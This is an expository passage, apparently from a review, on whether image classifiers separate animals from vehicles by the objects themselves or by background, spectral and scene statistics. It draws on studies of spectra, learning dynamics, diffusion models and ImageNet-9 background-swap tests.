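The amplitude spectrum does not directly record where in the picture the energy is. GIST, a descriptor for whole scenes, adds coarse information about location. Oliva and Torralba (2001) showed that the spectrum plus rough location is enough to estimate general properties of a scene's layout, which they call its spatial envelope. The name "GIST" refers to what people take in at a single glance, however complex the picture (Oliva and Torralba, 2006, *Building the Gist of a Scene*).

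A typical version of the descriptor applies 32 filters, one for each combination of four sizes of detail and eight orientations. It then averages each filter's response within each cell of a 4-by-4 grid over the picture, which gives 512 numbers. These can capture a smooth top, a strong horizontal line in the middle and fine texture at the bottom, but they are too coarse to trace the outline of a horse. The descriptor's code page, *Modeling the shape of the scene*, reports that an average of 83.7% of pictures received the correct label.

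Recognising a scene is only half of what a background-based classifier would need. Suppose a program first decides whether a scene is natural or built and is right with probability $p$. It then answers "animal" for natural scenes and "vehicle" for built ones. If a share $q$ of the pictures follow that pairing, and the program's mistakes are unrelated to the exceptions, its accuracy is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

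Suppose a program guesses "animal" or "vehicle" only from the type of scene. If it identified the scene correctly 90% of the time, and 90% of pictures showed the object in its usual type of scene (both figures are invented), it would be right 82% of the time. Even with perfect scene recognition, it would be right only 90% of the time, because one picture in ten shows the object in the other type of scene. A network that sorted 97% of the same pictures correctly would have to use some information besides the type of scene.

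### Finding animals with a spectrum

According to Wichmann (2010), *Animal detection in natural scenes*, Torralba and Oliva proposed in 2003 that a simple statistic based on the power spectrum can predict whether an object is present in a natural scene. Vision researchers then tested the idea on animals, usually with the task of separating pictures with an animal from pictures without one. The pictures without animals therefore covered much more than vehicles.

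*Classification of natural scenes using global image statistics* (2005) describes a linear classifier that used only the spectrum. It was right about 70% of the time, and 67% of the time with just two measurements at high spatial frequencies. Both results are well above the 50% expected from guessing between groups of equal size, but modest for a task people find easy.

The modest score is less surprising given how similar the average spectra are. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* compared animal and non-animal pictures in Corel, a commercial library of stock photographs, and in a second collection, ANID. The average spectra differed by 33% of a standard deviation in Corel, with a maximum of 65%, and by less than 12% in ANID, with a maximum of 38%. If a measurement has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both groups, and the group means are $d$ standard deviations apart,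 the best single cut-off classifies a picture correctly with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest difference in Corel would therefore give 63% accuracy, and the largest in ANID 58%. A classifier has to combine several weak measurements to do much better.

Adding location to the image statistics helps classification. In *How Natural are Natural Scenes?*, Drewes, Huebner and colleagues described each picture by frequency, orientation and position, and tested both a classifier and people on Corel and on a newer collection from Tübingen. They also found a photographic artefact in Corel, whose photographers consistently used a shallow depth of field that kept the centre of an animal picture sharp and left the upper regions out of focus.

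| | Corel | Tübingen |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using frequency, orientation and location | 78% | 73% |
| Classifier made independent of the focus artefact | 74% | 62% |
| People | 89% | 81% |

In the scheme of four sources, a blurred upper region is a background statistic, but it has nothing to do with where animals live. It would help identify a dog in a car park as well as a deer in a wood. The useful regions lay mostly in the upper half of Corel pictures, and in the centre and along the lower border of Tübingen ones, so a baseline from one collection can't stand in for another. A good score on either may also depend more on how photographers take pictures than on animals' habitats.

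### People don't need the spectral cue

Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Classification of natural scenes*, tested whether people use the spectrum to detect animals. They ran a spectrum classifier on 11,000 pictures and kept 400 that it had classified very well or very badly. People were also faster and more accurate on the pictures that were easy for the classifier, as we would expect if they used the spectrum.

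The researchers then gave all 400 pictures the same amplitude spectrum. The classifier necessarily dropped to chance, since it relied on differences in the spectrum, while people did only slightly worse. People also still found the same pictures easier, so whatever made those pictures easy was correlated with the spectral cue in the original photographs but remained after the cue was removed.

Wichmann also found, in a fuller set of experiments, that performance was essentially independent of the power spectrum. The suggested explanation is that stock photographers tend to isolate the animal from its background, which changes the spectrum and may also make the animal easier to see. An earlier study, *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes* (Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner, 2005), used 1,476 pictures and found that people needed 20 to 30 milliseconds of viewing to reach 75% correct, whether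 or not the spectra were equalised.

Monkeys can also recognise animals without differences in the Fourier spectrum. In *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*, a macaque chose correctly on 68.5% of its first encounters with new, equalised pictures. The paper cautions that the spectrum may still contribute something in ordinary photographs. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues, 2012) reports that people detect the animal before they have access to the type of scene, the reverse of the order expected if they infer the animal from the scene.

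This shows that a visual system can make little use of image statistics even when they predict what an image contains. It doesn't establish how much a neural network relies on them.

### Filtered and scrambled animals and vehicles

De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, tested how well people and networks could tell animals from vehicles in the same pictures. They collected 576 colour photographs, half of animals and half of vehicles, all in real surroundings, and balanced them for brightness and contrast. Fourteen people saw one degraded version of each picture, once, for 800 milliseconds. The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, which have between 8 and 201 layers. All had been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers fine-tuned them on 3,130 other pictures to answer "animal"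 or "vehicle".

The researchers degraded the pictures in three ways. Low-pass filtering removes fine detail and leaves a blur. High-pass filtering removes the broad patches of light and dark and leaves thin contours. Phase scrambling mixed varying proportions of random noise into each wave's phase but left the amplitude spectrum intact. Wichmann describes a 1982 demonstration of the importance of phase, in which Piotrowski and Campbell combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. The result always looked much more like the picture that had supplied the phases.

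For each observer, De Cesarei and colleagues estimated the level of degradation at which accuracy was 80%. The paper's filter thresholds appear to be base-2 logarithms of cycles per picture, and the values in the table are converted on that assumption. The cut-off is the frequency at which the filter has removed everything. A lower number means better performance for low-pass filtering, but a higher number is better for the other two types of degradation.

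| | Low-pass cut-off (cycles per picture) | High-pass cut-off (cycles per picture) | Share of random phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 65 | 58% |
| DenseNet-201 | 18 | 13 | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 11 | 42% |
| VGG-16 | 21 | 14 | 37% |
| AlexNet | 35 | 11 | 34% |

The scrambling column is the most direct test of the spectrum's role. If the networks had sorted the pictures by their amplitudes alone, scrambling should have made little difference, but all four fell to 80% when random noise made up between a third and 43% of the phase mixture. The spectrum alone therefore can't explain how these networks tell animals from vehicles. However, phase carries the arrangement of the whole picture, so scrambling breaks up the background as thoroughly as the object, and a network that relied on scene layout would fail too.

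The test also measures which information the networks used, and they had been fine-tuned only on intact pictures. A classifier trained on scrambled pictures might well find useful information in the spectrum, as the animal detectors with 70% accuracy did.

The gap between people and networks was widest for high-pass pictures. People could still sort them with everything below about 65 cycles removed, whereas the networks needed frequencies as low as 11 to 14 cycles. The networks evidently depended more on coarse information. This would fit the idea that they use the background, since sky above road is a coarse pattern, but the rough outline of a cow is a coarse pattern too.

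De Cesarei and colleagues also checked whether people and networks gave the same answers to the same pictures. Two observers with accuracies $p_h$ and $p_c$ will agree by chance at a rate of

$$p_h p_c + (1-p_h)(1-p_c),$$

which is 58% if both are right 70% of the time. Agreement was above this level for the two most severe degrees of blurring and of scrambling, so some pictures pushed people and networks towards the same answer. A surviving outline could do this, and so could a patch of blue that suggested an aeroplane. In one high-pass condition the two agreed less often than chance would predict.

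In a second experiment, the researchers flattened the spectrum of every picture before fine-tuning by boosting fine detail, which is usually weak. This step is called whitening, and the retina and the next stage of the visual pathway seem to do something similar. Whitening raised the networks' high-pass thresholds to between 22 and 38 cycles, much closer to the human figure. Results on blurred pictures got somewhat worse, and those on scrambled pictures hardly changed. The weakness with fine detail therefore depended on the statistics of the pictures the networks received, not on a fixed limit of their designs, so "networks see coarsely" is a poor general premise for an argument about the split.

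### Visual similarity and similarity of meaning

In *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) observed that many computer-vision methods assume classes with similar meanings also look similar, and tested this assumption experimentally. They used the results to build a measure of whether two pictures belong to the same basic-level category, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "terrier". The measure combines direct visual distance with semantic similarity, which would be pointless if the two were interchangeable. *Not just a matter of semantics* found that they do overlap, so a purely visual measure is a useful baseline for judging a network's agreement with WordNet.

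### Things that appear together

Co-occurrence, or which things appear in the same photograph, is a different kind of scene statistic. Lions seldom appear in pictures with buildings, so a building is evidence against a lion regardless of the picture's colours. A network has to recognise the building to use this evidence, so co-occurrence counts as background content in the scheme of four sources.

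Jérémie and Perrinet (2023), in *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, retrained VGG-16 as two separate detectors, one for animals and one for artefacts. Each learned from 2,000 ImageNet pictures, half with the target and half without. In the simplest version, which replaced and retrained only the last layer, the animal detector was right on 97% of new pictures. Combining the outputs of the two kinds of detector improved categorisation. Although the detectors had learned independently, the artefact detector reliably classed "animal" pictures as "not artefact", and the animal detector reliably classed "artefact" pictures as "not animal".

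Jérémie and Perrinet then made the test stricter by removing artefacts from the non-animal pictures and animals from the non-artefact pictures. Both detectors became less accurate at their own task but stayed above 80%. Neither could still do the other's task by detecting that its own category was absent. Part of the original advantage had therefore come from the make-up of the picture set.

This could have happened in two ways. Real photographs of animals may contain few artefacts, as the lion example suggests. Each ImageNet picture also has a single label, and most of the classes that aren't animals are artefacts, so "not an artefact" is almost equivalent to "animal", whatever is in the background. The stricter test removes this labelling shortcut but doesn't measure whether animal photographs contain few artefacts.

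The shortcut is even easier when vehicles are the only alternative to animals. A network with a good vehicle detector and no general feature for animals could still separate the two groups. A clean split is therefore evidence that the network has a feature for at least one of the categories, and testing whether it has one for the other requires a third group, such as fruit or furniture.

Several further tests in the same study narrow down which image statistics could be responsible. The original VGG-16, with its scores for all animal labels added together, detected animals with 99% accuracy. This fell only to 96% when the pictures were upside down or in greyscale. For the retrained detectors, Jérémie and Perrinet also cut pictures of 256 by 256 pixels into square tiles and shuffled them. Accuracy stayed high with tiles 64 pixels wide but dropped sharply with tiles 32 pixels wide. Shuffling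 the sixteen larger tiles destroys the kind of arrangement that a 4-by-4 GIST grid records, so the detectors can't have needed it. However, each tile still contained its own fur, grass or brickwork, and the test can't show which of these mattered.

In a control, retraining worked poorly when the target was 500 randomly chosen classes. Nguyen and Kornblith's networks had learned random groupings almost as well as natural ones, but they could learn which classes belonged together. That is hardly possible with 1,000 target pictures spread over 500 classes, or about two per class. Animal pictures must therefore share something that VGG-16 already represented and that a single retrained layer could pick up from a small sample. The control doesn't show whether animal pictures share a kind of body or a kind of place.

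### Baselines

Accuracy at telling animals from vehicles means little unless we know how simpler methods score on the same pictures. The simplest baseline ignores the picture and always answers "animal", which is right 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 because six of its ten classes are animals. A network with 80% accuracy makes half as many errors as this baseline. Comparing it with coin-tossing would overstate the reduction in errors as 60%. Averaging the accuracy on animals with the accuracy on vehicles avoids this problem, because always answering "animal" then scores 50%.

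The next baseline fits a simple classifier to each picture's mean colour, which is just three numbers. Mean colour reflects green fields and blue skies as well as animals' brown coats. A layout descriptor such as GIST adds texture, orientation and rough position. A linear classifier on the raw pixels is another useful comparison.

The most demanding of these baselines is an untrained network with the same design and random weights. Its layers still filter and pool the picture, so a classifier fitted to its output can exploit many regularities that the network never learned. Adam and colleagues found no coherent structure in the loss kernel of an untrained network, but such a classifier could still perform above chance. The comparison is fair only if all the methods get the same training pictures. Jérémie and Perrinet's version of VGG-16 that started from random weights reached 64% on the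 animal task, under a limited computing budget, against 97% for the version with pretrained layers. Most of that difference comes from what the pretrained layers had learned from ImageNet about both objects and backgrounds.

A strong baseline shows that the pictures contain enough information for a network to separate animals from vehicles while ignoring the objects, so the split could reflect only scenes. But a network may not use that information. In the animal-detection experiments, an image's spectrum helped predict whether it contained an animal, yet people barely needed it. A network that beats the baseline could still be relying on scenes. For example, one that recognised meadows in any season would outperform mean colour and GIST without detecting any animals.

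The pictures that a baseline gets wrong are more useful than its overall score. Suppose a classifier that uses only colour and layout reaches 80%, and a researcher keeps the fifth it gets wrong, such as a brown lorry among trees or a white dog on a pavement. A network that sorts by the same statistics should do worse than chance on these pictures, because the statistics point to the wrong answer. A network that gets most of them right must be using something else, which could be the object itself or more detailed information about the scene.

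## What networks learn first during training

A network's progress through training can show which cues in a set of pictures it picks up first. Adam and colleagues saved copies of Inception-v1 at several points during its training on ImageNet and drew a loss-kernel map for each. Two pictures lie close together on a map if the same small changes to the weights tend to raise the loss on both. By step 710 (a step is one update of the weights, after a small batch of pictures), the map showed a weak gradient from animals to things. Dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, many other groups had separated by step 3,290, and by step 5,298 the map had settled into clear regions that matched WordNet.

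The map at step 710 could have looked the same whether the network first learned something like the concept of an animal and then filled in the kinds, or first separated animals from things because of grass and white studio backgrounds. Adam and colleagues measured how often neighbours matched in colour for different values of $\gamma$, but only in the finished network. Repeating that measurement at each checkpoint would show whether the early gradient follows colour more closely than the final map does.

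### Why broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains the order of learning using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output the item's properties, such as "can fly". It is linear, meaning it multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by a second, with no clipping in between. A single table could compute anything the two can, but using two changes how the network learns.

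The theory breaks the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with the properties that go along with it, and has a strength $s$. With a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode contrasts animals with plants, and weaker modes contrast the bird with the fish and the tree with the flower. If the weights start out small and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, the amount of a mode that the network has learned by time $t$ is

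$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small starting value and $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, so learning is slow while both are small and then speeds up. The mode comes within $\varepsilon$ of its full strength after a time of about

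$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is proportional to $1/s$. A network with only one layer of weights would learn all the modes at the same pace under these conditions.

Suppose, for example, that a horse and a frog share fifteen properties, a truck and a ship share another fifteen, and each of the four has two of its own. The mode that contrasts animals with vehicles is then four times as strong as the mode that contrasts the horse with the frog, so in suitable units the strengths are $s=4$ and $s=1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the network learns the broad contrast in about $1.5\tau$ and the fine one in about $4.6\tau$. The fine contrast takes 3.1 times as long, instead of 4, because of the logarithm, and this ratio approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink. When the network has nearly finished learning the broad contrast, it has learned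 only 17% of the fine one.

This calculation depends only on which items share which properties, not on what the properties are. The fifteen shared properties could be eyes, legs and a mouth, or grass, leaves and soil, and the formula would still predict that the network learns broad distinctions first.

The timing of learning can't separate object properties from scene properties if they always occur together. If the horse and frog images contain both eyes and grass, and the truck and ship images contain neither, then eyes and grass belong to the same mode and the network learns them along the same curve.

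Saxe and colleagues' model puts the shared structure in the outputs, but an image classifier's labels are a flat list and the shared structure is in the pictures. The order of learning still seems to hold. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) extends the formula to correlated inputs. In the simple case of one picture per class and a separate label for each, the strongest contrast is again learned fastest. That contrast now comes from whatever the pictures of animals have in common, including their backgrounds.

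Rubruck and colleagues also found an earlier stage, in which a network outputs the average label for every picture. A network learning to tell animals from vehicles on all ten CIFAR-10 classes would begin by giving every picture a 60% chance of being an animal, because 60% of the pictures show animals. They proved that this happens in linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants added to a layer's output). They also observed it in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and in people who learned a similar task over three days. An excess of "animal" answers very early in training may therefore reflect only the larger number of animal pictures.

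### How far a linear rule on pixels goes

Experiments on real photographs give some idea of what the first useful cue is. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network to tell animals from objects on CIFAR-10. The "objects" were the four vehicle classes. To keep the groups equal, they used only four of the six animal classes: bird, cat, dog and horse.

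They compared the network with a linear classifier on the raw pixels:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i.$$

A linear rule computes a score from an image's raw pixel values and assigns the image to one group if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. The best such rule separated animals from vehicles correctly about 75% of the time. When the groups were instead the first five and last five CIFAR-10 classes, each a mix of animals and vehicles, the best linear rule was right only about 58% of the time. Animals and vehicles evidently differ in their raw pixel values much more than these two mixed groups do.

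To find out how much of the network's success the linear rule could explain, Nakkiran and colleagues used mutual information. Let $Y$ be the correct answer for a picture, $F$ the network's answer and $L$ the linear rule's answer. Measured in bits, $I(F;Y)$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier of two equal groups. $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is what the network's answer still adds once the linear rule's answer is known. The difference,

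$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L),$$

is the part of the network's success that the linear rule accounts for.

Early in training, $\mu$ was close to $I(F;Y)$, so the linear rule accounted for nearly everything the network had learned. By the time the network's performance matched the linear rule's, that share was 80% for animals against objects. A random classifier as accurate as the linear rule, but with unrelated mistakes, accounted for 31%. These figures come from a table in the appendix. The main text gives them for the first-five-against-last-five task instead, but the table seems to be right. It lists random-classifier shares of 31% for animals against objects and 2% for the other task. These roughly fit the shares expected from two classifiers with unrelated mistakes, which would be about 24% if both were right 75% of the time and less than 3% if both were right 58% of the time.

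Nakkiran and colleagues stress that a network's decision boundary may be very complex even when a linear rule gives almost the same answers as the network on real pictures.

A linear pixel rule cannot separate an object from its background. It might give weight towards "animal" to green near the bottom of the picture and brown in the middle, and weight towards "vehicle" to blue near the top. For a dog on a lawn, the grass and the coat would then both add to the same total. A researcher could not reliably separate object from background by splitting that total into a part from the centre and a part from the border, because objects are often off-centre and a truck may fill most of a 32-by-32 picture.

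The rule is also too simple to recognise object content. It can't respond to an eye in every position, and it would score a black horse very differently from a white one in the same pose. So the first part of the split this network learned came mostly from statistics of the object, the background or both.

For a well-trained network, the linear rule leaves much more unexplained. Accuracy of 75% on two equal groups corresponds to about 0.19 bits, and 95% to about 0.71 bits. Since $\mu$ can't exceed the linear rule's 0.19 bits, the rule could account for at most about a quarter of the success of a network with 95% accuracy. The network must get the rest from something more complex, such as recognizing the shape of a horse or a street.

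### Does the network keep its first rule?

Nakkiran and colleagues report that $\mu$ levels off near the linear rule's performance, $I(L;Y)$, and stays there for the rest of training. They conclude that the network retains the linear classifier, meaning that it keeps doing well on the pictures the classifier gets right. This does not by itself show that the old colour-and-layout rule still operates inside the finished network.

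But a network could reach the same value after discarding the rule completely. Suppose it learned to identify every object perfectly from its outline. Its answer $F$ would then always equal $Y$, and what it added to the linear rule would be all the uncertainty that the rule had left, $H(Y\mid L)$. The measure would be

$$\mu = H(Y) - H(Y\mid L) = I(L;Y),$$

which is exactly the observed plateau. Any perfect classifier gives this result, however it works. The finding does rule out a network that gains new successes by giving up old ones, which is what Nakkiran and colleagues wanted to know, since they were trying to explain why networks do well on new pictures.

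As with other baselines, the pictures that the linear rule gets wrong would be a better guide to whether that rule still influences the network's output. If it does, the network should be less confident about those pictures, although a more complex rule based on background could also lower its confidence. Changing a picture's statistics directly would be an even better test.

### Copies with the same means and covariances

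In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) replaced the CIFAR-10 training images with synthetic ones. For each class, they computed the mean, which is the average picture, and the covariance, which measures how every pair of pixel values varies together. They then trained a network on random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the same mean and covariance.

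The mean and covariance of a class's images capture its average colour, the usual layout of colours and the average power at each spatial frequency, so they include most of what a simple baseline would measure. They leave out how waves of different frequencies line up to form edges and outlines, so images generated from them alone look like coloured noise, with no horse and no recognisable meadow.

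A network trained on the copies was nevertheless as accurate on real CIFAR-10 photographs as a network trained on the photographs themselves, for about the first 50 steps. With 128 pictures per step, this is about 6,400 pictures, or roughly an eighth of one pass through the training set. Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sets of more realistic artificial pictures:

| Training images | Steps for which accuracy on real pictures matched ordinary training |
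|---|---|
| Gaussian copies with the right means and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from a set of generative networks, one per class | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model, labelled by another network | About 2,000 |

These results are for ResNet-18, but the same order appeared in several other designs, including a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It also appeared in a network already trained on ImageNet, so it doesn't depend on starting from random weights.

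In a solvable model with a single artificial neuron, they could follow the order in more detail. If we call the two groups animals and vehicles, with average pictures $m_A$ and $m_V$, the neuron's weights first point along the difference between the averages and then take account of the variation within each group:

$$w \propto m_A - m_V, \qquad\text{then}\qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(m_A - m_V).$$

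Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. The second rule gives less weight to pixel values that vary a lot among animals or among vehicles, such as the brightness of the sky. More complex regularities influence the weights only later.

Refinetti and colleagues also tested a task with two broad classes, close to the animal–vehicle split. One group contained cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses, and the other planes, cars, ships, trucks and birds. They put birds with the vehicles to make the groups equal, choosing birds because pictures of birds and ships typically have blue backgrounds. Early in training, a small convolutional network trained on images drawn from two Gaussians, one per group, classified real pictures as accurately as the same network trained on real pictures. Training on ten Gaussians, one per class, gave higher accuracy only later.

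This is good evidence that a network can begin to learn a coarse split from statistics alone. It is weaker evidence on whether the split is between kinds of object, because the researchers deliberately moved birds to the side whose backgrounds they share. A useful comparison would put birds back with the animals and test whether training on the Gaussian copies still matched ordinary training for as long.

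Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the two networks work the same way. The network trained on photographs might already use some outlines without being more accurate as a result. Testing this requires giving pictures with altered statistics to a network trained on ordinary pictures.

### Giving one class the statistics of another

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real pictures and checked at many points in training how the networks labelled artificial or edited pictures.

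Their main edit gives pictures from one class the mean and covariance of another while changing the pixel values as little as possible on average. If class $P$ has mean $m_P$ and class $Q$ has mean $m_Q$, a picture $x$ from $P$ becomes

$$T(x) = m_Q + A\,(x - m_P),$$

where the matrix $A$ turns the covariance of $P$ into that of $Q$. If a network relies only on means and covariances, it should treat a truck edited in this way towards "frog" as a frog.

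Early in training, after about 1,000 of roughly 65,000 steps, a ConvNeXt network gave more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 pictures the label of the target class. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that ignored the edit should score well below that, because it would confidently choose the original class. A simpler edit, which mainly changes the average value of each pixel, had its greatest effect at about step 500.

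Belrose and colleagues also tested the networks on random images that matched real images only in their means, or only in their means and covariances. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on the images that matched only in their means. On some datasets, certain networks were briefly more accurate on images with independently drawn pixels than on real photographs. People can't tell what the artificial CIFAR-10 images are supposed to show, so at this stage the networks were classifying images with no recognisable object or place.

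These results pool all pairs of classes, so the effect on the animal–vehicle split is uncertain. CIFAR-10 allows 90 edits from one class to another, of which 48 cross between animals and vehicles and 42 stay within a group. If every edit within a group had worked and every edit between groups had failed, the overall rate would still have been about 47%. That pattern is unlikely but possible, so a rate of just over 40% does not prove that early networks classified edited images of trucks as frogs. Separate results for each pair would settle the point.

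The edit also changes the whole picture. In one of the paper's examples, a simpler edit gives a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel statistics of goldfish pictures. The dog's fur takes on a reddish tint, and the grass turns a slightly darker green. If a network then classified the picture as a goldfish, either change could be the cause. Applying the edit only to the object, or only to its surroundings, would separate the effects of object and background statistics.

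As training continued, the networks became less sensitive to means and covariances, and by the end their accuracy on the altered images was often below chance. Below-chance accuracy is what we would expect if the networks had gone back to classifying an edited truck as a truck. Network size made very little difference. The pattern was much weaker on simple datasets such as handwritten digits, where means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images.

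The late decline is evidence against one version of the deflationary reading, in which a finished network still sorts pictures by average colour, layout and spectrum. If it did, giving a picture of a truck the statistics of a frog picture should still move it to the animal side. But the edit leaves many outlines in place, including those in the background, so a finished network that still labels the picture a vehicle could be recognising the truck or the street. The test also measures only the network's labels, and the internal split could still follow simple statistics after the labels no longer do.

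Early statistics might also have lasting effects in other ways. Refinetti and colleagues cite work by Achille and colleagues, who found that later training couldn't undo the effects of certain deficits in the images a network saw early on, especially deficits in low-level statistics. A network could therefore stop using average colour to choose its labels and still have an internal layout that average colour helped to create.

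It would be useful to know whether the animal–thing gradient on the ImageNet map appeared during this early phase. Step 710 falls between the two peaks that Belrose and colleagues found, but the step counts aren't directly comparable because the networks and datasets were different. Refinetti and colleagues left ImageNet for future work because their method would need a generative model for each of the dataset's 1,000 classes.

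A simple statistic of a network's internal activity can also depend on complex statistics of the picture. In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) studied networks that recognise handwritten digits. The inner layers worked mainly with the means and covariances of their inputs, while the first layer also extracted more complex correlations from the pixels. In an image classifier, an early layer could likewise turn information about outlines into a shift in the next layer's average activity. Any difference between the mean representations of animals and vehicles at a late layer could therefore depend on quite complex features of the picture.

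### A parallel in image generators

Diffusion models, which generate pictures, also settle broad distinctions before fine ones. They learn from pictures with added noise. To make a new picture, a trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The broad-to-fine order occurs as the model makes a single picture, so it is only a parallel to the order in which networks learn.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, analysed the process with methods from statistical physics. If $a$ is a training picture and $z$ is random noise, the noisy picture at time $t$ is

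$$x(t) = a\,e^{-t} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,z.$$

Generation runs this process backwards, from large $t$ to zero. At first the emerging picture could still end up in any class. Then, at what the paper calls the speciation time, it commits to one. The paper's example is a collection of horses and cars, in which each new picture goes towards one category or the other. For two classes, the speciation time $t_S$ satisfies

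$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the pictures along the direction in which they vary most. The left side is the variance that remains from the original pictures along this direction, and the right side is approximately the variance of the noise. The class becomes fixed roughly when the two are equal. If $\Lambda$ were 400, $t_S$ would be about 3, and the original picture's contribution would be only 5% of its full size. The class would be settled while the image still looked like noise.

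The researchers checked this in a simplified model with two groups of data. They stopped generation partway, made two copies of the unfinished image and completed each with different random noise. Copies made very early in generation ended up in the same class half the time, as expected by chance, while copies made near the end almost always did. The researchers also report that experiments on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other collections of real images support the theory.

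The early commitment doesn't show whether the distinction comes from the objects or their scenes. $\Lambda$ comes from the covariance of whole pictures, so a large difference between grass and road would increase it just as a difference between horses and cars would. In the paper's ImageNet illustration, one path ends in a panda and another in a seashore, so one of the two classes is a kind of place. The theory also assumes that the model has learned the training data exactly, which practical models avoid because it would make them reproduce their training pictures.

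Two later papers extend the theory. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases in models whose data are discrete rather than continuous. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate two linked kinds of data together. The link splits the speciation transition, so what the two kinds share and what distinguishes them become fixed at different times.

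The second result suggests an experiment, although the paper is not about objects and backgrounds. A researcher could treat the object and its surroundings as the two linked parts, interrupt a model partway through generating a horse in a meadow, and complete the unfinished image many times to see whether the meadow becomes fixed before the horse. If it did, the early stage of generation would be better described as determining the scene than the animal.

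## Changing the background and watching the prediction

When an experiment edits a whole picture of a dog on grass, a change in the model's label could come from the change to the dog's coat or to the grass. Researchers can separate the two by cutting the dog out and pasting it onto a road, which changes only the background. Most tests of this kind record only the label, but researchers can also use the pictures to measure distances between the network's internal representations, which is a separate kind of evidence.

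### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues (2020) grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. A program traced the outline of each object, and the researchers recombined objects and backgrounds in several ways. They called the collection ImageNet-9. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other on the nine broad ones.

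| Test pictures | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only, with the object's box filled in | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The background gap is the difference between the second and third rows. Using the unedited photographs as the baseline would mix the effect of the background with the effect of the editing, because they contain no pasted objects. The gap is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the designs Xiao and colleagues tested, it was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes.

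The nine-class network had a larger gap because it scored higher when the background suited the object. The two networks scored almost the same on random backgrounds.

Networks trained on whole photographs of the nine classes scored 42–46% on backgrounds, about as well as the networks mentioned earlier that were trained only on backgrounds. Ordinary ImageNet networks scored 12–21%, compared with 11% for guessing, so a standard classifier seems to use much less background information than it could.

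Nobody has fully explained why ImageNet training reduces reliance on the background. Finer labels might make a network rely more on the object, since two breeds of dog can be photographed on the same sofa. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training networks on the same photographs with between nine and 144 labels. The gap was 2.3 points smaller with 144 labels than with nine, a small reduction in a gap of at least 13 points. Extra training pictures made no noticeable difference.

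Changing the backgrounds during training had a much larger effect. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored about 15% on backgrounds alone, barely above chance. When every object stood on a background from the next class in the list, it was 22 points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network, but it was less accurate on unedited photographs (73% versus 86%). Another network was trained on pictures that paired each object with a background from the next class. It scored 8% on backgrounds alone, below chance, presumably because it had learned to associate each kind of background with a class other than its own. How much a network relies on backgrounds therefore depends heavily on how its training pictures pair them with objects.

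The 2020 figures are also out of date for stronger models. OpenAI's CLIP model learned to match pictures with their captions, using 400 million pairs. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report that a large version of CLIP scored 91.9% on the random backgrounds of ImageNet-9, and 95.2% when they isolated the object first. A smaller CLIP model scored 81.1%.

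### Why the background gap does not measure the split

Seven of the nine classes are animals, one is vehicles and one is musical instruments. A network that mistakes a bird for a fish because of the water behind it has still classified the bird as an animal. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other eight classes, three quarters of the errors on animal pictures would likewise be confusions with another animal.

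The random backgrounds are skewed in the same way. An animal gets a background from one of the seven animal classes 78% of the time and a vehicle background 11% of the time. Only 17% of the pictures put an animal on a vehicle background or a vehicle on an animal background, so the most useful pictures for this question, such as a cow on a road, are rare in ImageNet-9.

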